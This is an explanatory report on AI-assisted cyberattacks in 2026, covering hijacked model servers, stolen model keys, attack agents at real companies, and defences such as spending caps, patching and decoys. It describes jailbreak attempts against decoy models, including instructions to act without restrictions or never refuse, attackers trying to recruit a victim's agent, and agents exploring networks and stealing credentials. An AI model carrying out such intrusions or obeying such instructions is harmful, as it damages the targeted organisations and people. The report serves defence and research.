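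Jailbreaks came from only about 33 addresses. According to Lenhard, one of these visitors clearly wanted the model for cyberattacks and sent instructions describing it as a tool with no restrictions. Lenhard mentions no visitor who, like the captured agent, sent a large set of attack tools with a plan for using them. Some attackers may have gone unnoticed, because a request for help with an intrusion can look like ordinary programming and need no jailbreak.

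Other visitors tried to change the server. Ollama has functions for creating, copying, deleting and downloading models, and anyone can use them on an open server. In one campaign, partly in French, somebody tried to save a version of the model for later use, with instructions never to refuse. Others tried to read protected files through these functions, and three senders tried to use the decoy to scan the network behind it.

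Lenhard thought the most novel attack was trying to replace the server's model. An intruder who controlled the model's replies could steer any legitimate user's coding agent that relied on the server. The model owner's colleagues would then become the targets, and the intruder would not need to send an attack agent.

### An attacker who tried to recruit the victim's agent

Flowise is a platform for building AI agents. It connects models to an organisation's databases, tools and stored credentials, so a badly protected Flowise server can give an intruder access to these as well as free use of the models. On 19 October 2026, Sekoia, a French security company, published an account of an attack on a decoy Flowise server it ran.

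The attacker stole the credentials on the decoy and then tried to turn the decoy's AI agent into an interactive assistant for attacks, partly by giving it real information gathered about possible targets. The attacker had apparently chosen what to investigate and wanted the model to do the analysis.

Sekoia could follow the attempt closely because it controlled the server. But the case involved one attacker on one decoy, which is too little to tell how common this behaviour is. The attempt also differs from the captured agent's design, because the attacker tried to use an agent that someone else had built.

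### The US retailer: typed commands, then generated scripts

Decoys can record what attackers want, but they have no real defences for them to overcome. *How AI Revived a Stalled Attack on a U.S. Retailer*, also from Symantec, describes a September 2026 intrusion into a US retailer's working network, where security software was blocking the attackers.

On 21 September, the attackers ran a few commands on the retailer's public web server and then stopped for about 12 hours. When they returned, they worked by hand. Symantec examined 110 actions, which averaged about 45 characters. Three contained typing errors that the attackers corrected within seconds. Security software stopped every malicious program they tried to run, including one they launched five times in about 20 minutes.

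On 23 September, the attackers submitted around 50 scripts in roughly two hours. The median script had more than 500 characters, and none contained a typing error. Each script ran several checks, labelled the results, handled errors and limited how much text it returned. The attackers moved to a second server in ten minutes through a component supplied with SolarWinds Orion, the retailer's network monitoring software.

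The attackers worked on at least six servers besides the web server, and later stole credentials for the company's central user account system. Symantec saw no theft of customer data or encryption of files. The attackers were most likely after money, since they searched scripts connected with the shop tills for passwords.

#### How Symantec recognised the model's work

Long, tidy scripts like those in the May intrusion are weak evidence by themselves. The comments in the scripts from the retailer's case are much better evidence. Several scripts opened with a hypothesis, referred to results from earlier in the attack and revised a previous conclusion. According to a comment in one script, an earlier test of a server had used an unreliable connection and had to be repeated from another machine.

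Nobody could have written that comment before the attack began, and though a person could have written it during the attack, they would have had little reason to explain so much in a script meant to run once.

Symantec cited the timing of the commands as evidence that a person relayed them. At least seven seconds separated any two submissions, and pauses of two to eight minutes came before changes of strategy. Symantec could not identify the model. If a person did relay the commands, the model proposed what to try next and the person decided whether to run it, so the model had less independence than the one GTG-1002's operators used.

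#### Did AI rescue the attack?

Symantec found similar labelled scripts from 18 September, before the failed typing began, on three of the retailer's database servers, so the attackers had probably been using AI already. The sequence of failure and then success may therefore not show that AI was decisive. Perhaps one member of the group used AI and another did not, or the group used it only for difficult jobs. The comments disappeared between 19 and 22 September and returned in a different style, so the attackers may also have changed models.

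A more skilled person could also have taken over on 23 September. But the quick progress through unfamiliar software suggests that the model helped, especially since none of the techniques was new and the scripts contained the reasoning that led from one attempt to the next.

Symantec linked some of the files and servers in the case to intrusions in July and August that showed no signs of AI. If the same people were responsible, an existing group had added an AI model to its usual methods. Symantec's count of AI-assisted attacks rose in September, possibly in part because investigators were learning which signs to look for.

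### Agents working behind a web shell

In other attacks, the pace of the commands made it less likely that a person was copying and pasting them. *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026), published on 24 November, described campaigns investigated by Unit 42, the research and incident response group of the security company Palo Alto Networks. According to *Hackers' AI Agents Ran Real Break-Ins at Machine Speed* (Faisal, 2026), Unit 42 tracked more than ten campaigns between July and September, against organisations in government, logistics, hospitality, manufacturing, agriculture and education.

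Every campaign began with a web shell, a small program that an intruder plants on a web server to send it commands. A person found the way in, set the objective and made the strategic decisions, such as telling the agent to target a payment system. The agent explored the network, collected passwords, tried to gain more control of each machine and moved to others. It then reported back in a machine-readable format.

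The median gap between commands was 23.9 seconds while a person was in control and 1.4 seconds after the agent took over. Nobody can read a page of results and type a sensible reply in 1.4 seconds. But as with Palisade's decoys, speed alone isn't enough to tell a model from an ordinary script.

The agents' responses to failure are more informative. One tried five ways to gain control of a machine and, when ready-made attack programs would not run there, built its own version on the spot. Another, at a US hospitality and gaming company, failed to get cloud credentials with an older method, then succeeded with a newer one. It then examined 20 AWS services in eight regions and went straight for payment and financial data.

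A developer could write a script for any one of these situations, but a script for all of them would be much harder to write and would not normally include notes explaining each decision. Unit 42 found section headings in the commands of every campaign and visible reasoning notes in more than half. Symantec found the same kinds of traces at the retailer. But if investigators used such traces to identify the campaigns, finding them in every one is less surprising, and the total may leave out agents that leave no notes.

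#### How long the agents worked

In one campaign, the agent was active for 140 minutes over two days and ran about 800 different commands, an average of one every 10.5 seconds. In the longest campaign Faisal mentions, it ran more than 8,000 commands over 12 days, or fewer than 30 an hour on average. Either the agent was idle for most of that time or it often had to wait, perhaps for its operator.

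An attack's speed also does not show how much damage it did. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to move from a Linux server to a Windows server, began planting web shells there within two minutes, and put them in more than 40 places on that server over the next 26 minutes. The extra copies make the intruder harder to remove, but they still count as one break-in.

### Attackers who exposed their own control panels

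Investigators usually have to infer from pauses and comments how much of an attack humans carried out. With Cairn, an openly available attack system that coordinates several AI agents, they could look at the operators' own screens. The security company NorForge reported in *Inside Cairn* (Snorre, 2026) that it had found more than 20 Cairn control panels that anyone on the internet could open and that were probably in criminal use.

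In the panels, a person entered a target and an objective, and the agents investigated the target, looked for weaknesses and tried to break in. This is better evidence of who chose the target than anything in a victim's logs. But a panel is not necessarily evidence of crime, because NorForge also found a considerable number that seemed to belong to legitimate security testers, whose clients the exposure put at risk.

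Unit 42's *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026), published on 12 November, described how attackers used the same software to breach organisations in those sectors. The attacks were only partly autonomous. EconoTimes' *Unit 42 Reports AI-Assisted Intrusions at 10 Organizations* (2026) reported that human operators ran 25 operations in August and September against at least 19 organisations, and gained access or retrieved data at ten of them.

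Ten out of 19 can't be treated as a success rate, because Unit 42 could not match every operation to a target. There may have been more targets, and several operations may have aimed at the same organisation. Ten successful intrusions are still much stronger evidence than a set of instructions on a decoy, because they show that agents of this general kind can get into real organisations after a person has picked the target.

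A single operator can also run many agents at once. Acronis' *BOSSAI*, published on 4 November, described one person using 12 AI agents against organisations in 11 countries, including Taiwan's emergency services. The number of countries shows how widely the operator aimed, but gives little indication of how many attacks succeeded.

### Thirteen minutes inside an internet provider

Microsoft's report of 1 December described an attack on an unnamed internet service provider. The attackers entered through a web application on a Linux server and used their own copy of CyberStrikeAI, a platform for AI-assisted security testing. Within seven minutes they were querying subscribers' names, addresses and phone numbers, according to ThreatRoundup's *AI-Assisted Intruders Hit an ISP’s Subscriber Data in Seven Minutes* (2026). The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised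 Three Peer Servers* (2026) reported that planting web shells on three more servers took 13 minutes.

The attackers adapted to what they found rather than simply running through a list. They read the application's settings, recovered the credentials for its database, and then used the application's own code to query it. When the servers could not connect directly to the outside, the attackers set up a relay inside the network within minutes. Either a model or an experienced intruder who knew this sort of application could have made these choices.

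Microsoft said that AI assisted parts of the work and did not call the attack fully autonomous. The attack's link to CyberStrikeAI shows which tool the attackers had, but not how many decisions a model made. Microsoft found the same habits in seven other intrusions, whose victims included a government body, a national rail operator, a retailer and two universities.

### The company whose own models helped the intruder

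In most of these attacks, nobody has reported where the model came from or who paid for it. An exception from earlier in the autumn comes closest to combining LLMjacking with an intrusion at a real company. *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* (Cruz, Bareil and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who used several agents to break into a company's network in less than ten hours and then demanded a ransom. Unit 42 estimated that human teams would normally need about two weeks to do the same work.

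The attacker entered through a public API. One agent mapped the company's internal services, and others searched its code for passwords and keys. The attacker used these to reach the system where the company stored its most important secrets, and later obtained keys to its cloud account. Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* reported that the attacker used the cloud keys to run the company's own AI models and support further moves.

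This hijacking happened near the end of the attack. The agents must have been running on other models until then, and Unit 42 did not say that the attacker had stolen access to those. The captured agent's operators, by contrast, wanted a stranger's model to plan the attack from the start. Using the victim's models makes the attacker's requests harder to pick out among the company's normal ones.

A person set the objectives and made the important decisions, while the agents carried out the tactical work, shared results and changed their plans. Unit 42 found parallel calls to several models and files that the agents used to pass information to each other. During the ransom negotiations, the attacker also admitted using AI, but this is weaker evidence because someone demanding money has a reason to sound formidable. The attacker had one of the agents write an 80-page report on the company's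 security, which may also have been meant to make the attacker seem formidable.

The attacker also tried to hide backdoors in the files that define the company's cloud systems, but rules protecting those files from unapproved changes stopped the attempt. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research quoted in eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Helped Breach an Enterprise Network in Under 10 Hours* (2026), called the attack "a human-directed intrusion". His description matches Unit 42's evidence, but he was commenting on the published account and had not investigated the attack.

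### How common are attacks like these?

Unit 42's Piazza told IT Brew that AI attacks were still rare. The Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote on 16 November that attackers were increasingly moving from basic prompting to autonomous multi-agent frameworks, in which several agents divide a task. Its report covered misuse of Google's Gemini models and of other companies' tools.

Both statements can be true, because a rare kind of attack can grow quickly and still be rare. The autumn reports are stronger evidence of growth in AI-assisted attacks than of their total number. Symantec counted dozens of AI-assisted attacks, Unit 42 counted more than ten campaigns and a further 25 operations with Cairn, and Microsoft counted eight intrusions. Adding these figures together would be unreliable, because each company counted something different and two of them may have investigated the same attackers.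 None of them gave the number of ordinary attacks over the same period, so the counts don't show what share of attacks involved AI.

In its description, Google also uses "autonomous" in a narrower sense than people do when they discuss Skynet mode. A multi-agent framework can assign tasks and combine results without a person but still start with a target that a person typed in, as Cairn did.

### What LLMjacking cost in 2026

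Google's security company Mandiant responded to several LLMjacking incidents in 2026, at financial, retail, technology and transport companies in North America, South America and the Asia-Pacific region. Fraudulent charges in individual incidents exceeded $100,000 in a single day. At some organisations the total reached $1 million before the intruders lost access, according to The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026).

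In its best-known estimate from 2024, Sysdig calculated that an intruder could spend $46,080 a day. Mandiant's figures come from real incidents and are more than twice as high. They are probably not typical, because a company is more likely to call in outside investigators after a very large bill than after a small one. They also include charges that a cloud provider may agree to cancel, so the final losses may be lower.

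#### Half a million calls in a working day

In the most extreme case Markovic described, one intruder made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours and left the victim with nearly $1 million in charges. That is at least 17 calls a second, far too many for one person to make by hand, so the traffic probably came from many customers or automated programs.

It also works out to almost $2 per call. Under the earlier assumptions for a full run, a step of the captured agent would cost about seven cents, so these calls must have involved much longer texts, much more expensive models or both. At $2 a step, 100,000 steps would cost about $200,000. Any cost estimate for an attack agent therefore depends heavily on which model the agent finds.

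The intruder was supplying keys to Jet Night, a resale service. Jet Night offered unlimited use of what it said were the most advanced models for about $60 a month, while a comparable legitimate subscription cost between $100 and $250. Google concluded that the service could make a profit only with stolen keys. The victim's $1 million bill supports this conclusion, since it equals the price of about 16,700 monthly Jet Night subscriptions. A dishonest seller could also save money by secretly supplying a weaker model, which may be why so many visitors to Vectoral's decoys wanted to know which model they had reached.

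Jet Night used the messaging service Telegram to announce several outages. Google thought they probably happened because victims had found the intrusions and cancelled their keys. When a key is cancelled, a reseller's service is interrupted until it gets a new one. An attack agent with a single stolen key would have the same problem if the key were cancelled during an intrusion.

#### Who steals the access and who sells it

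Google found that one group often breaks into companies while another runs the resale service. These services, known as LLM mixers, collect stolen access from several suppliers. In a separate case, an intruder registered a web address that looked like the address of one of the victim's internal machines and used it to pass the company's AI access to a reseller's paying customers. In June, Lenhard had described a similar trade that relied on stolen keys and on accounts registered in bulk.

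Most of the intruders started with stolen cloud credentials. One group collected keys that programmers had accidentally published on the code-sharing site GitHub and tested them with requests too small to set off the owners' alerts. A group Google calls UNC6993 set up a fake sign-up page for a community of AI users. Visitors who followed the page's instructions pasted in a token that let the group use their accounts without a password.

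Some intruders then searched code, databases and access logs for more credentials. Theft of computing can thus grow into a wider break-in, even if no model directs any part of it. Google's account of the trade focuses mainly on resale, and the bills do not show what the final customers did with the models. The million-dollar figures therefore show how much access criminals can steal, but they are not evidence that attack agents used it.

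### Which parts of the captured agent's design have worked elsewhere

Poireault described the captured agent as designed to run a full attack without human intervention. Investigators have now seen most of its parts in use, though usually in different attacks and with a person directing them.

| Part of the design | Evidence elsewhere by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Scanning for exposed models | Seen many times, including on Vectoral's decoys |
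| Running a model at somebody else's expense | Seen many times, with bills of up to $1 million |
| Letting a model choose the next action in a real break-in | Seen in Unit 42's web shell campaigns |
| Collecting passwords and data | Seen in several real organisations |
| Directing attacks with a hijacked model | Seen with stolen keys; on an open server, known only from VAPT's practice attacks |
| Letting the agent find its own targets | Seen in part, in the case Deepwatch described |
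| Having the agent install cryptominers on the systems it enters | No confirmed case |
| Working through tens of thousands of steps without approval | No confirmed case |

The strongest evidence for hijacked models comes from cases where the attacker had a stolen key. These include the ransom case and the attacks that Anthropic linked to suspected members of ShinyHunters. The part of the captured agent's design that drew most attention was that it did its planning on a stranger's open server. Nobody has yet documented an agent breaking into a real organisation that way.

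Humans still chose most of the targets. Cairn's operators typed them in, and the other attackers Unit 42 described provided access to each organisation before handing over to the agent. The agent in Deepwatch's case was a partial exception.

The 12-day campaign is the closest known comparison to a run as long as Skynet mode allowed. At the May intruder's pace, 100,000 steps would also take about 12 days, but the campaign produced only about 8,000 commands, and a person still made the strategic decisions.

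## How owners of AI models and their targets can defend themselves

The captured agent's operators had to find a usable model, get it to cooperate, break into a badly protected system and keep a miner running there. Defenders can interrupt the attack at any of these stages, but different people control each one. For example, the owner of a target can't close a stranger's open model server.

| Stage of the attack | What can interrupt it | Who has to act | What it leaves uncovered |
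|---|---|---|---|
| Finding an open model | Authentication, and no access from the internet | Model owner | Stolen keys |
| Using a stolen key | Spending caps, alerts and logs | Model owner | Use that stays under the cap |
| Getting the model to plan an attack | Refusals, monitoring and bans | Model provider | Self-hosted models |
| Breaking into a target | Fast patching | Target's owner | Unknown flaws, and tools left open without a password |
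| Taking passwords and data | Fewer secrets in files, narrower permissions | Target's owner | Data that the compromised program needs for its own work |
| Mining and reinfection | Monitoring, and fixing the original flaw | Target's owner | Anything the intruder has already taken |

According to Antipov, Symantec advised organisations to block unauthenticated access, restrict what agents may do and track spending on models. This advice is mainly for model owners.

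### Closing open model servers

If only programs on the same computer use a model, the owner can block all connections from the network. If an office shares the model, a firewall can limit access to the office network, and staff elsewhere can join that network through a virtual private network, which is an encrypted link. In both cases, scanners on the internet will get no reply from the server.

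The server should still require a key, because an intruder on any office computer could otherwise use the model freely. If the server program can't check keys, the owner can put another program in front of it that does. The owner of an AI gateway also has to replace the placeholder key from the setup instructions. A visitor to Zenity Labs' decoy tried that key, and it worked.

Owners can only protect servers they know about. Markovic reported that the captured agent was meant to look for internal test systems set up in a hurry, which a company may have no record of. Since June 2026, CISA has required US federal agencies to identify their publicly exposed systems and confirm the list of exposed addresses every quarter. Quarterly checks are too infrequent for model servers, since many are open for only a few days. A company can scan its own addresses every day with the same model-list query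 that hijackers use.

### Limiting what a stolen key can do

Giving each program its own key makes theft easier to contain, because the owner can cancel one key without stopping the other programs. But the thief may still have access after the owner cancels the stolen key. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* reported that a group Google calls UNC6993 tried to create more keys and switch on more services in victims' cloud projects. Another intruder repeatedly created and deleted short-lived service accounts (accounts for programs) and checked the victim's billing page to see how much the activity cost.

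Google advises owners to look for changes to their AI accounts and treat any unauthorised activation of a service as a critical security event. It also recommends least privilege, which means giving each account only the permissions its work requires. A thief can't use a key to create new accounts if the key only allows requests to one model.

#### How a daily spending cap limits the loss

Suppose a company normally spends $300 a day on a commercial model and sets a cap of $500. A thief steals its key and starts just after midnight, spending at a rate of $100,000 a day. Mandiant saw charges above that in some incidents, according to Muncaster (2026), in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*. There are 1,440 minutes in a day, so the thief reaches the cap in:

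$500 ÷ ($100,000 ÷ 1,440) = 7.2 minutes

If the supplier counts charges immediately, it starts rejecting requests at about 12:07 a.m. If its count runs an hour late, the thief can spend another $4,167 before the rejections start. The table also shows what would happen if the cap reset every night and nobody noticed for ten days.

| Arrangement | First day | Ten days |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | $100,000 | $1,000,000 |
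| $500 cap, charges counted immediately | $500 | $5,000 |
| $500 cap, charges counted an hour late | $4,667 | $46,670 |

The cap would also stop the company's own programs, so the company would probably notice the theft in less than ten days. It would face an interruption instead of a huge bill. If its customers depend on the model, the company may prefer a higher cap with an earlier warning.

Some suppliers' "budgets" only send a warning and let the spending continue, so the owner has to check whether the account's budget actually stops it. The spending cap should cover the whole account, since a thief who can create new keys could get around a limit on one key. The credentials that programs use should not allow anyone to raise the cap.

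Mandiant's published figure for costs is more than $100,000 in a full day. TechRadar wrote that costs can reach six figures in six minutes. If so, even a short delay in counting charges would be very expensive.

A cap helps the agent's targets much less. At the earlier estimate of $0.0675 a step, the $200 a day that the company doesn't normally use would pay for about 2,960 steps. An agent that stayed within that amount could finish its 100,000 steps in 34 days without interrupting the company's programs.

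#### Logging requests

An owner who keeps copies of prompts has a good chance of recognising an agent like this one. A simple program can compare the tool definitions in each request with a list of tools the company uses. About 74 unfamiliar tools, many of them for attacking web software, would be hard to explain as ordinary work.

Logging may also deter resellers like those in Sysdig's first case. Other intruders turned logging off, so the owner needs an alert when that happens. Prompt logs can contain private information from staff and customers, so the owner has to protect the logs.

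### Restricting MCP servers and agents

An MCP server needs authentication as much as a model server does, and its owner should also limit what each tool can do. For example, a company's support agent that looks up customers' orders only needs a tool that accepts an order number and returns that order. If the tool could run any database query, an intruder could use it to copy every record.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre recommends deciding who is responsible for an agent before connecting it to real data, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The organisation should know who owns the agent, approves its access, monitors it, reviews incidents and can stop it.

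These limits reduce the damage but can't eliminate it. An agent that answers customers' emails has to read them, so an intruder who controls the agent can read them too. Requiring a person to approve deletions, payments and new accounts would still prevent some of the worst outcomes, if that person checks each request properly.

### Why targets have to patch within days

The captured agent mostly relied on known techniques, and software makers had already fixed many of the flaws such techniques exploit. But organisations typically take three months to patch flaws that attackers are exploiting, according to a Moody's finding that Infosecurity Magazine reported in October 2026.

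On 10 June 2026, CISA (2026) ordered US federal civilian agencies to fix the most dangerous flaws first. It warned that AI may further shorten the time between a patch's release and the first attacks. Attackers can use a patch to find the flaw it fixes by comparing the old and new versions of the program, and a language model can speed up that comparison.

Under CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), an agency considers four questions about each flaw:

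- Can people reach the affected system from the internet?
- Is the flaw in CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers have already exploited?
- Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
- Would the attacker gain full control of the system, or only partial control?

CISA publishes answers to the last three questions for every flaw with a public catalogue number, so the agency only has to answer the first. A flaw with the worst answers to all four would be an ideal target for the captured agent.

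Smith (2026) reported in *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk* that such flaws have a three-day deadline. The security company Tenable explained that the deadline also covers less extreme cases. The four questions have 16 possible combinations of answers, which CISA sorted into five tiers. If attackers have already exploited a flaw that gives full control, the agency has three days to fix it and must check whether someone has already broken in, even if the system is not on the public internet and the attack is hard to automate. Some other combinations have the same deadline but don't require that check.

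Agencies can postpone fixing less dangerous flaws, according to the government technology news site MeriTalk. This makes the three-day deadline more realistic, since an agency with thousands of systems can't fix everything at once.

Smith reported that agencies had 180 days to meet the new deadlines, a period that ends on 7 December 2026. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for US government use, set the same date for its suppliers to adopt matching rules. The directive doesn't bind private companies in general, but CISA's acting director, Nick Anderson, encouraged them to follow it, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*.

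Even three days can be too long. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) described a flaw in Ivanti Sentry, a gateway for mobile devices, that attackers exploited within 24 hours of someone publishing a working demonstration. Attackers exploited a LiteLLM flaw within 36 hours and targeted databases containing keys to model providers. An owner who can't install a patch that quickly can disconnect the system from the internet until it is patched.

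Patching also doesn't help if the owner has left a development tool open without a password. The tool may be working as its makers intended, leaving them nothing to fix.

### Protecting secrets and finding miners

The captured agent was meant to collect passwords and keys from configuration files. An organisation can move these into a secrets manager, a service that gives programs passwords and keys when they need them. An intruder who can only read files will then find much less, but one who controls a program can still request any secret that program can. In the May intrusion, the attacker used stolen cloud credentials to open a secrets manager. Each program should therefore have access only to the secrets it needs.

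A miner often keeps a computer's processor busy even when few people are using the computer, and it usually connects to a mining pool. Owners can watch for both signs, although a miner can limit its processor use to be less noticeable. The mining script that reached Symantec's decoy would have deleted activity logs, so it is safer to send copies to another machine.

To prevent reinfection, the owner also has to fix the flaw that let the intruder in, look for other ways back into the system, and replace any passwords and keys that were on it. CISA's requirement to check for an earlier break-in addresses the same problem, since a patch may not remove an intruder who is already inside.

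### What model providers can stop

A company that runs a commercial model can examine requests, refuse them and ban accounts. Anthropic used these powers against GTG-1002. But if the attacker has a stolen key, the provider should cancel the key and contact the account's owner before considering a ban.

An attacker who divides the work among several providers is harder to spot because each provider sees only part of the attack. Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose a common standard for alerts about malicious agents and an international exchange where model providers, cloud companies and others could combine their evidence. The exchange does not exist yet, and its members would need to agree on what customer information they could share.

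None of this works against an attacker who self-hosts an open-weight model, which is one whose weights, or parameters, anyone can download. The company that trained the model doesn't see the requests and can't ban anyone from using a copy. It can only make the model less useful to attackers before releasing it.

### What Moonshot's filtering achieved

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, British and US government testers found that the model's safeguards did not block offensive cyber work and that it helped develop attacks without objecting. Kimi K3 was well behind the leading US models but set a new high for open-weight models.

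Moonshot tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced in October, less capable of hacking. It removed cyberattack material from the training data, and the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, according to Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The test required the model to find and exploit software flaws in a controlled environment. Moonshot also removed cyberattack material from the exercises for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success, according to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026).

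The filtering doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but the model still succeeded at about four out of five tasks. Its predecessor had scored 33%. General progress in programming and planning therefore added far more hacking ability than the filtering removed.

Filtering a model's training data is harder to undo than training the model to refuse. Someone who removes a model's refusals, as was done to one of the models VAPT requested, can use what the model already knows. If the data was filtered, they would also have to teach the model some of what is missing. Anyone with the weights can still do that by training the model further on attack material, and Moonshot can't stop them.

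The test is also an imperfect measure of how useful the model would be to the captured agent, because the agent came with its own tools and the model mainly had to choose targets, select tools and interpret results. These are general planning skills, which Moonshot wanted to keep.

Size may be a greater obstacle for hijackers. Moonshot puts the model in the 3-trillion-parameter class. Even at half a byte per parameter, the weights would take up 1.5 terabytes, far more than a home graphics card can hold.

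Moonshot also argued that open-weight models can improve security by letting more organisations examine their own software. A model's ability to find flaws can help both attackers and defenders, so filtering it out also hurts defenders who rely on these models.

### Decoys that detect and delay agents

Defenders can also take advantage of an agent's need to interpret what it finds. *Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, 2025) presents 15 ways to do this, grouped into six strategies. The techniques exploit weaknesses of language models, including biases, limited memory and the way models divide text into tokens.

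The "cloaks" hide valuable systems through misdirection. For example, a false description might lead an agent to conclude that an important server has nothing worth taking. The "honey" consists of honey-tokens, which are bait such as a fake password. No legitimate user has any reason to try the password, so if someone uses it, the defender knows there is an intruder. The researchers designed honey-tokens specifically for language models, and these can help a defender tell an agent from a person.

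The "traps" keep an agent busy, for example by drawing it into a loop in which each result seems to require another step. The researchers also induced an agent to run untrusted code, which could give a defender access to the attacking machine. This would be risky outside a laboratory because the machine might be a stranger's infected computer, and breaking into it could be illegal even in response to an attack.

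The researchers tested their defences on 11 Capture the Flag machines, deliberately vulnerable practice systems that each hide a piece of text for the attacker to find. They assumed the defender had no inside knowledge of the attacking agent. The defences protected all 11 machines, and the researchers released a free tool, CHeaT, that adds them to a network automatically.

This is a good result, but 11 machines is a small sample. A defence that failed on one machine in five would still have about a 9% chance of protecting 11 in a row. The study also dates from 2025, and newer models may detect bait that worked on older ones.

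Most of the techniques don't rely on prompt injection, so VAPT's instruction to treat text from a target as data would give it only limited protection. An agent that ignores planted instructions can still treat a false description of a server as true.

When an agent uses a hijacked model, trapping it in a loop costs the model's owner money. If the loop wastes 10,000 steps, the target gains time, but at $0.0675 a step the owner pays another $675. It is therefore better to use a trap to raise an alarm and then block the agent than to keep it running for as long as possible.

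#### The proposal for agent honeypots

Mittelsteadt and colleagues want researchers to build decoys for autonomous attackers and use them to learn how such agents behave in real conditions. Palisade's use of planted instructions and response times was an early version of this idea. Mittelsteadt and colleagues ask governments and philanthropists to fund public research and create incentives for companies to develop such decoys, and they ask people who already run honeypots to start collecting data on agents.

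Investigators often can't tell from ordinary records whether an attacker used AI, so better evidence of this kind would be useful. In one case, Sophos could establish that attackers had used AI partly because they had left their development framework on a device its investigators could examine. A decoy can instead present a visitor with a situation designed to tell a model from a script.

Mittelsteadt and colleagues don't expect decoys to be enough. They also recommend digital identities for legitimate agents that deal with critical infrastructure, and AI systems that sort security alerts. Attack agents may vary their behaviour, imitate legitimate agents or work slowly enough to avoid notice.

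Attackers can also learn to recognise decoys, and some agents already skip suspected ones. This could help defenders a little, since an overly cautious agent will also avoid some real systems. But decoys will then tend to catch the less careful agents, and researchers could underestimate the rest.

A decoy model server that sends a standard reply like Symantec's is safe but easy to recognize as fake. A decoy that runs a real model could keep the attacker connected for longer, but the model's answers might help the attacker break into someone else's system. The operator would have to let the model answer harmless test questions while blocking any request for the agent's next action.
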